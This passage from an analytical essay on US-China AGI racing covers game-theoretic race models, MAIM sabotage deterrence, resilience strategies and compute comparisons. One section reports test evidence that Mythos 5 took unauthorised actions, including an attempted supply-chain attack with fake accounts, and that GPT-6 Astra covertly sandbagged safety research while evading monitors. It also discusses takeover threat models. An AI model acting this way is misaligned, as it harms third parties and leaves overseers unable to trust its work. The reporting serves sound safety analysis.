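| Choices | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 each | 60 each |
| Cautious while the rival accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerating while the rival is cautious | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 50 each | 35 each |

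Suppose both countries are cautious and one of them considers accelerating. Its chance of being first would rise from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. Accelerating would therefore gain it (0.5 − x)(A − B) and cost it c, so it is worthwhile if:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In the example the left-hand side is 0.2 × 80, so the threshold is 16.

When c is 10, a country gets 66 by accelerating alone and 60 if both are cautious. Whatever its rival does, each country does better by accelerating, so both accelerate and get only 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 25, accelerating alone brings only 51, so neither country has a reason to abandon mutual caution. But if both are accelerating, neither gains by stopping alone. This is a coordination game, since the countries have to settle on the better outcome together.

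A country that slows down while its rival accelerates does worse at any value of c. It gets 34 instead of 50 when c is 10, and 19 instead of 35 when c is 25. The difference is always 16, because the rival's choice already subtracts c from both countries' payoffs. So a government could be terrified of a rushed AGI and still have no reason to slow down alone.

Such a government has to judge how likely its rival is to be cautious. If the loss is 25, caution is the better choice only when that probability is above 64% (16 ÷ 25). If the loss is 160, the threshold falls to 10%. Inspections can help by making each country more confident that the other is being cautious.

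### How a small change in belief reverses the advice

The cost, c, is roughly the probability of catastrophe that accelerating adds, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause. Suppose that loss is 200, twice the payoff for coming first. Accelerating then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe if c is 10, 8 points if c is at the threshold of 16, and 12.5 points if c is 25. If one adviser puts the added risk at 7 points and another at 9, the first should recommend accelerating, while the second should recommend a deal if China can be trusted to keep it. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. For someone who puts the loss at 1,600, perhaps because it would mean human extinction, the threshold is 1 point.

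Only the risk added by racing matters in this calculation. MIRI expects superintelligence to escape control by default, so it might think a careful project would be almost as dangerous as a hurried one. Racing would then add little risk, and it would be the better choice in the model. MIRI itself recommends halting development, but countries in the model can't do that, because one of them always builds AGI.

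Each country's beliefs also affect what the other does. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same benefits and risks. If the United States instead thought the cost was 10 and China thought it was 25, the United States would accelerate whatever China did. China would expect this and accelerate too, since it would get 35 by accelerating and 19 by holding back. The less worried government effectively decides for both, so evidence that AI is dangerous may have to convince both governments before it changes what either does.

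### Repeated choices and the limits of the model

In another version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and they earn returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose both start out cautious, but each will accelerate permanently if the other does. With a cost of 10 and the ordinary returns left out, a country that accelerates first gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise its rival accelerates too, and the first country can expect 50. Staying cautious brings 60, so accelerating first is better only if AGI has more than a 62.5% chance of arriving before the rival responds.

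Repeated choices can sustain cooperation even when a single choice would produce a prisoner's dilemma. This works only if each country can detect cheating in time, and works less well when AGI seems close. Cooperation is also easier if two cautious countries earn more from their AI before AGI arrives than two accelerating ones, and harder if a country can earn a lot by accelerating alone.

The case against lone restraint assumes that both countries suffer the loss once either accelerates, even if the cautious one develops AGI first. This is questionable because the cautious country's AGI should be safer. If both countries suffered the loss only when the accelerating country came first, a country in the example would do better to hold back alone once the loss was above about 53. Two projects also give misaligned AI two chances to escape. If two hurried projects were much more dangerous than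 one, lone restraint could again be the better choice, a possibility Abraham and colleagues suggest exploring in future work.

The model also combines misalignment, misuse and war in a single cost. This helps explain why countries race, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do about the danger. Better defences against biological attacks, for example, might reduce the harm from misuse but have no effect on an AI that schemes against its developers. Including war is also awkward because two cautious countries are always safe in the model, when in reality they might start a war by mistake.

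Root also begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, but here each country is tempted to sabotage the other. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, yet both choose sabotage. Adding wonder weapons or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. So does repetition, although it can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model, so governments shouldn't count on a longer race being calmer. Both models allow cooperation when the shared danger is great enough, though in Root's the dangers add up over time and the countries cooperate on nonproliferation.

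### Mutual assured AI malfunction

For Root, mutual sabotage is a bad outcome that countries have trouble avoiding. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect sabotage, but they think the threat of it could keep the peace. When they published their strategy in March 2025, Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt was a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start by covertly degrading a training run and go as far as destroying data centres.

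The full strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and staying competitive, but most of the debate has been about MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM is what states would do by default, even without an agreement. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and those rivals could not rely on promises. Russia, for instance, would not be much reassured if the United States said its AI was only for peaceful purposes.

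Rivals would also be able to act against a racing country. The largest AI data centres are hard to bury because of their size and heat, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting against these threats would take time and money that the country would want to spend on AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They think this is the most plausible way for one state to leap far ahead. It could also lead to loss of control, because people would have little oversight while AI systems designed their successors. That risk would give even the state's allies reason to worry.

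MAIM's supporters want to make this standoff less likely to turn into a war. They propose that governments discuss what would provoke them, escalate in steps, and avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like a bid for dominance. Eventually, governments could inspect each other's data centres. (*AI 2040* builds a similar threat into a treaty by having each country put new data centres where the other could seize them.)

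In Abraham and colleagues' model, the threat of sabotage would make accelerating less likely to succeed. If the threat raised the cautious country's chance of coming first from 0.3 to 0.4, the threshold in the example would fall from 16 to 8, and a cost of 10 would be enough to make mutual caution stable.

### Would the threat work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that MAIM would deter a determined country. Such a country would lose about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having its rivals sabotage it, so it may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if a country raced anyway. The country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and threats aimed specifically at recursion might push it towards safer methods. They also think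 a country would give up if it expected its rivals to keep escalating. These are reasonable answers, but delaying a race is much less than the original promise that no state would dare to bid for dominance.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so it isn't clear that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. If it couldn't, there would be less need for sabotage, since the country behind could catch up.

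Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that this approach requires a level of AI progress that other states can detect and interrupt in time. A nuclear strike is obvious, but companies automate their research gradually. He also argues that recursion might last only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years.

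They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But both sides would notice a cyberattack that blacked out American cities, whereas a recursion would happen inside a company's data centres, and a rival might have to decide whether to attack before it knew one had begun.

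Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This is a strong argument against missile strikes, but sabotage need not destroy every target. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that China could insert malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. American officials might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes.

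Mazarr's more serious worry is that MAIM would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching for signs of a breakthrough and liable to misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove those dangers. But under MAIM, governments would also prepare to attack each other's AI projects while leaving their own exposed, and those preparations could make a false alarm more likely to start a war.

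Mazarr also thinks MAIM draws the wrong lesson from the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be able to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that their proposal is preemptive. They say it doesn't depend on retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is not very reassuring, because China, unlike Iran, could respond with a nuclear attack.

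Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to happen, taking China as the country that might attack:

- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks.
- If both of these happen, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down.

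Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how someone can find each step of the argument fairly convincing and still think MAIM probably won't happen.

Delaney also distinguishes predicting that states will behave this way from recommending it. If the threats led to a joint slowdown, there would be more time for alignment research, and the United States and China would share the future. If they led to a nuclear war, the result might be worse than an uninterrupted American race. Deciding whether to recommend the threats requires judging how hard alignment is and how bad it would be for China to have a large share of power, even though blaming the race was supposed to make those judgements unnecessary.

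### The Rideout strategy

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, later helped develop an alternative, the AGI Rideout strategy, which he and Frelinger published in April 2026. It is meant to make the United States resilient enough to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

The strategy starts from the danger of believing in a first-mover advantage. If leaders in the numerical example thought coming first was worth 200 instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 36. A cost of 25 would then no longer hold them back, even if they were wrong about the value of coming first. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI is unlikely to let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender can use decoys and keep its systems offline, and the attacker can't rehearse against the real target.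 But Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still attack.

Other work at RAND supports this concern. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable benefit from being first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's crisis exercises who believed in a first-mover advantage also wanted a more aggressive response.

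Frelinger and Mueller draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Submarines and hardened missile silos, for example, allowed each superpower to absorb an attack and still retaliate, which gave each less reason to fire first in a crisis. For AI, they propose making the network of companies and infrastructure behind it more resilient, so that attacking that network achieves less. They also want the United States to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. This would make being behind less dangerous, and so weaken the case for racing or attacking.

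In the model, better defences raise the payoff for coming second. If they raised it from 20 to 60, the threshold would again fall from 16 to 8. Brian Jackson of RAND argued in July 2026 that resilience could even let a country that loses the sprint to AGI pull ahead later. That would depend largely on how well its firms, infrastructure and local governments coped with AI's risks.

Resilience could also encourage countries to take more risks. If it reduced the harm from an AI accident from 10 to 7 while halving the threshold to 8, the countries would still accelerate, though they would be better off because accidents and coming second would both hurt them less.

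Mazarr's version, called Resilient Equilibrium, adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. At home, it would strengthen cybersecurity, disaster recovery and critical infrastructure, and protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it.

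The promise not to attack may be hard to believe while each country is hiding its data centres from the other. Concealment adds to the uncertainty that Kreps considers the main danger. Under MAIM, hardening a project while refusing inspections is evidence of hostile intentions. If Washington adopted Rideout and Beijing expected MAIM, American preparations to survive an attack could look like an attempt to seize a lead.

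Mazarr's case for resilience depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly. He expects many separate advances over a long period, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. Scientific discoveries would need checking, and factories would take time to build, so governments could respond to one danger at a time, and losing a few months would rarely be decisive. If AI research sped up as abruptly as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, efforts to build resilience might come too late.

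Misalignment is a harder problem for both versions. A country might recover from a cyberattack, a power failure or even a small AI system that escapes, but resilience would help little against a superintelligence that had taken over its government and armed forces. Mazarr includes alignment and control in his programme, but only as the last item in a long list. Frelinger and Mueller don't try to slow development. Under MAIM, China could at least try to stop an American project that seemed about to lose control of its AI, but better protection of American data centres would make that harder.

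## What the evidence says about each threat

Authors who blame the race still have to judge how likely AI is to escape control, how close China is and how much a lead would help. These questions are partly factual, and there is now some evidence on each.

New evidence about either AI or China can reverse the advice by itself, but how far it should move someone depends on what they value. In the earlier invented example, a rushed project had a 30% chance of losing control of its AI, a careful one had a 10% chance, and an American slowdown had a 50% chance of giving a rushing China the lead. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led world would be as bad as losing control should still prefer racing to slowing down alone, unless the risk from rushing is above 55% or the chance that a slowdown hands China the lead is below 22%. Someone who thinks a Chinese-led world would be half as good as an American-led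 one should prefer slowing down if the risk from rushing is above 40% or the chance of handing China the lead is below 36%.

### How real is misalignment?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested several AI models on a cybersecurity challenge with access to the live internet and the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. UK AISI found that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took actions against outside people or organisations that nobody had authorised. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

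In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on people through software they rely on. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer spotted the code and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI then rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why this had happened. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The innocent explanation is that the model was confused. Models have some reason to doubt what testers tell them. Anthropic reports four other incidents in which Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

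But confusion doesn't explain everything. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When researchers asked it directly, it often said that an attack would harm real people, yet it frequently attacked in those same situations. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

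Incidents this serious seem to be rare. After its four incidents, Anthropic scanned a large group of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found no other cases as severe. But the scan would miss misconduct that showed no signs of internet access, and the reviewer was itself a Claude model.

OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles on some safety research. The company then compared the model's performance on matched coding tasks, framed either as safety research or as capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful). *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors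 mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

Agent-4 in *AI 2027* also underperforms on safety research, but to protect its own plans. GPT-6 Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble many people. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. Instead, the model handed in worse work without saying so, which is worrying because a company that relied on it for safety research might be unable to tell whether a method had failed or the model hadn't really tried.

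In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind the report would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

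A low rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities won't last long and is weak evidence about the next model. The reasons that would still apply to later models, such as good monitoring, are the ones METR found weakest.

Even so, these findings fall well short of the takeovers in the scenarios. The 2026 evidence bears mostly on two of the assumptions behind RAND's "AGI Coup", that AIs acquire goals that conflict with humanity's and that oversight fails. Mythos 5 broke the limits of a task, apparently to complete it, but AISI did not show that the model was pursuing its own aim across tasks, as Agent-4 does. Oversight did partly fail, since OpenAI's monitors missed most of the underperformance and an outside maintainer had to stop the malicious code.

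There is much less evidence that AIs would collude or could overthrow governments. A single agent was responsible for the fake accounts in AISI's test, and neither investigation reported models conspiring with one another. One careful maintainer defeated the attack, and a state would be far harder to overpower. A takeover would also require an AI to be both determined and secretive for a long time, whereas Mythos 5 was determined and GPT-6 Astra was secretive only on individual tasks.

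The lack of evidence for a takeover is only mildly reassuring. A model too weak to take over has no reason to try, whatever its goals, and a capable schemer would avoid leaving signs. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replications, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

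Someone who ranks China first would have reason to reconsider if researchers found the same hidden aim in unrelated tasks, or found separate models covering for each other. Such behaviour would be especially worrying if it became more common as models improved. The gap in GPT-6 Astra is a small sign of such a trend, since the older model lacked it and it grew with training.

Evidence could also reduce concern about misalignment. Suppose one team of researchers secretly trained hidden goals into some models, and a second team could reliably tell which ones. If the second team then found no hidden goals in the models that companies use, someone who ranks misalignment first would have a good reason to worry less about it. Better behaviour in ordinary tests would be weaker evidence while models can often tell that they are being tested.

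### How close is China, and does it want AGI?

The case for ranking China as the top threat is stronger if China is near the frontier of AI and trying to pass it. In a report for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's aims and concludes that its approach to AGI is probably a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy, but Stokes thinks it might never guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

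Other analysts are more definite, but they disagree with one another. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) calls AGI a top-priority project in the Communist Party's increasingly centralised technology planning. The institutions involved include the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city government and the science ministry. Johnson argues that success would tie AGI models to the Party's system of government, which would shape how China aligned and exported them.

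Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a US House committee the opposite in April, saying that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to reach AGI. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* reaches a similar conclusion from an April 2025 Politburo study session, whose main message included an "application-oriented approach" to AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds the same emphasis among companies, which compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, although DeepSeek's and Alibaba's leaders do talk about AGI.

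CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks China is pursuing both aims by several technical routes. These include large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that use brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots or drones. Some leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI. If they are right, comparisons of chip counts and chatbots would miss part of China's effort.

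CSET's view fits the evidence best because the other findings can both be true. A government can fund an AGI institute while its leaders tell officials to concentrate on applications. Neither fact shows what those leaders would do if they came to believe the United States was a year from superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary commits fully to AGI only once he thinks China is falling behind.

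A country can gain power just by adopting AI, so the rival-state argument doesn't depend heavily on China's aims. Those aims matter more to how urgent the threat is, because the United States has more time to be careful if China isn't racing to build AGI.

Hardware is easier to measure than intentions. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye, who work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units at Horinger. From these they estimated how much heat each building could remove, which shows roughly how much power its computers can use. They excluded one of the site's three zones because it had too little cooling for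 powerful AI chips. The other two contained four finished buildings with a combined capacity of about 286 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four buildings were operating, partly because blurred colour around the cooling fans in an image suggested that the blades were turning. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time, they calculated that these buildings held about 113,000 of its chips. Together, the chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the American chip that researchers often use as a unit. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, and even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

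After a broad search, Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so the comparison of single sites probably doesn't overlook many large Chinese ones. National chip production shows a similar gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's expected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, a ratio in line with the 4% that Anthropic cites.

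Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

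Chinese companies also use American chips, so Huawei's output understates China's computing power, and US export decisions could change the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

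The gap between U.S. and Chinese models is much smaller. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts it at roughly two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Anthropic puts it at several months or more but admits that such estimates are necessarily uncertain.

China can be far behind in chips and close behind in models because following takes less computing power than leading. A company that follows can learn from published research and from the leader's models, and it avoids many failed experiments. Anthropic says smuggled and rented chips also help China keep up. The Asia Society points out that the gap in models narrowed while the United States was tightening export controls, and questions whether withholding chips can preserve a lead. If its doubts are justified, China would probably stay close even without the smuggled and rented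 chips.

The lag in months may also measure the wrong thing. Experts at a discussion organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argued that benchmarks are a poor guide to strategic risk. They wanted to know whether a system could automate much of research and development, work by itself for long periods, or affect military and strategic outcomes. A Chinese model could be two months behind on standard tests and much further behind on those abilities, or the reverse.

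Stokes and Ding both argue that a lead in models is also different from a lead in power. Chips help turn one into the other, because a country needs them to run AI as well as train it. If two countries had equally good models but one had 25 times as much computing power, that country could have roughly 25 times as many copies working on research or cyberdefence. The United States could therefore get much more work from its models than a rival whose models were nearly equal in quality.

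China may have its own advantages in using AI. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents state support for AI in robots and drones, which Beijing promotes both for commercial reasons and as a step toward AGI. If power came mainly from automated factories, the country with more chips might not gain the most.

Judging by the model gap, an American pause of more than a few months would let China catch up, but judging by the chip gap, China would then struggle to pull ahead, especially if AI systems were doing the research and needed chips to do it. Someone who trusts the model gap would therefore put the chance of America losing the lead in a short pause much higher than someone who trusts the chip gap. The latter might put it below the 22% in the example, and would then favour slowing down however much they feared a Chinese-led world.

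The case for ranking rival states first would look stronger if a Chinese company were first to automate AI research, if China's memory production grew much faster than Epoch AI expects, or if Beijing began concentrating its chips in one project, as it does in *AI 2027*. So far the chips seem fairly spread out. By August 2026, Horinger had used about 11% of the Ascend 910Cs, its main chip, that Huawei had sold by the end of March.

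### Does a larger American lead make AI safer?

If Anthropic is right that a close race weakens precautions, people who fear misalignment should want America far ahead too. They would then start with the same policy as people who put the threat from rival states first.

Ding writes in a footnote to his ChinAI critique that he is not convinced a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. He is glad that Anthropic wants to work with China on safety but thinks tighter chip controls would undermine that cooperation, especially if monitoring devices built into chips become a useful way to verify agreements. China has little reason to accept monitoring through chips that America won't sell it. Ding allows that the controls might still be justified, but asks Anthropic to acknowledge the damage to cooperation.

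In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) goes further and attacks the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects the three assumptions behind it: that the resulting lead would last, that rules slow innovation, and that racing without them improves national security. On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country would give up lasting safety for a temporary advantage. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. Much of the research he cites here concerns environmental regulation, which may not tell us much about testing AI models.

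Abiri's argument is strongest against governments that seek a lead by deregulating at home. Anthropic wants to lengthen the American lead by restricting China's access to chips and models, which doesn't require loosening American safety rules. But his doubts about whether leads last also apply to Anthropic's approach. If leads usually vanish within months, there will be little time to use one for safety.

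#### The model in "Racing to the Precipice"

To support his doubt, Ding quotes *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. The paper models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses how much safety to aim for, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

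A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When μ is small, the teams are close in skill, so a team can easily overtake another by cutting safety.

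The level of safety in equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice, depends on what the teams know. The number of teams is n, and Δ is the leader's capability minus the second-place team's. Safety is at most 1 in every case.

| What each team knows | The winner's level of safety |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | μ/(ne) |
| Only its own capability | c/(1 + (n − 1)e) |
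| Every team's capability | Δ/e |

The last result follows from the second team's incentives. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level slightly below s − Δ. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It prefers to lose as long as es is no larger than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake.

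With two teams, the formulas imply these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, disaster is less likely when skill matters more and more likely when the teams are more hostile. Surprisingly, it is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team without that information can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, whereas a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut would be enough to win. This weighs against Kreps's idea that governments should be open enough to follow each other's progress, although she is mainly worried about war, which the model leaves out.

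#### What the model implies about an American lead

The passage Ding quotes is about how the number of teams affects risk when each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams increases the risk when capability is low but can reduce it when capability is high, because the winner is then more likely to be skilled enough to take every safety precaution. The passage doesn't address whether a longer lead helps. Another result does, and it supports Anthropic's position. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so doubling its advantage (Δ) doubles its safety until it reaches the maximum.

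But the formula also includes enmity, and policies that lengthen a lead may also increase enmity. Suppose America's advantage is 0.4 and enmity is 0.8, so safety is 0.5. If tighter chip controls raised the advantage to 0.5 and enmity to 1, safety would still be 0.5. If the controls raised enmity but China found a way around them, AI would become more dangerous. This is a more precise version of Ding's worry about cooperation, and a better argument against Anthropic than the passage he chose.

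The leader's advantage is also its lead over whichever team comes second, and that team may well be American. To extend the model slightly, suppose the leading company is 0.5 ahead of China with an enmity of 1, and 0.1 ahead of an American competitor with an enmity of 0.2. Each rival on its own limits safety to 0.5. Doubling the lead over China would not raise that limit, because the American competitor would still hold safety to 0.5. A longer lead over China would help more if Washington also used the time to hold all American companies to the same rules. Anthropic hopes a lead will make governments more willing to do this, while Abiri sees politicians using the race as a reason to drop such rules.

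The model's assumptions limit its use as a guide to policy. It assumes that the first AI determines the entire outcome, which may make coming second look worse than it is. It also assumes that teams cannot inspect each other's safety or agree to improve it together, and that all safety work slows a team down. In practice, the benefits of some safety work make up for the delay. GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance, for instance, made it a less useful researcher, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to fix it.

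There is little direct evidence on whether companies with a lead are more careful. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release its powerful Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners fits its claim. But the main danger in that case was that others would misuse the model for hacking, and the later Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's test. A company can be well ahead and careful about who uses its AI without having solved alignment.

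Better evidence would come from comparing how long companies test their models when competitors are close and when they are far behind. Brundage found that testing times had shrunk under competition, but much of that competition was between American companies. If testing times grew after the American lead over China widened, and didn't shrink again as domestic competitors caught up, people who put misalignment first would have good reason to support Anthropic's programme. If companies used the extra time only to build stronger models, the same people would have more reason to want a deal.

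### What experts say when asked

Surveys could show how informed people weigh the two threats, but the answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI systems would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 10%. When the question was about future AI advances in general causing the same outcome, the median was 5%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the first figure should not be higher than the second.

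In the same survey, more than half of the researchers thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. That is part of what people fear about a Chinese lead, but rulers can repress their own citizens without leading in AI. The researchers gave probabilities for one danger and levels of concern for the other, so their answers can't be used to rank the two. They answered in 2023, before the misalignment findings of 2026.

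The January 2026 discussion at the Federation of American Scientists is more recent but was not a poll. Panelists stressed that American AI strategy has to account for China, and cautioned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. Neither source compares the two threats directly. A survey could do so by asking the same people, including officials, how likely each danger is over the same period and, separately, how bad each would be.

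## What officials and analysts chose in crisis exercises

RAND has run a series of exercises in which officials and analysts advise the President during fictional AI emergencies. Players have to say what they would do about a threat, not just what worries them, as in a survey. They face much the same choice as scenario writers, but they have two hours to make it, and their colleagues may disagree.

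### How RAND runs an exercise

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises require no preparation. In the standard version, 10 to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who recommend what the President should do in a crisis. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held it. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

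The scenario has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the group on a crisis, using fictional intelligence reports and public information, and the players discuss options that their staffs have supposedly prepared. In the second, the crisis usually gets worse, and the players decide again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response. Some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis. RAND sets the events 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, technology and the country's vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today.

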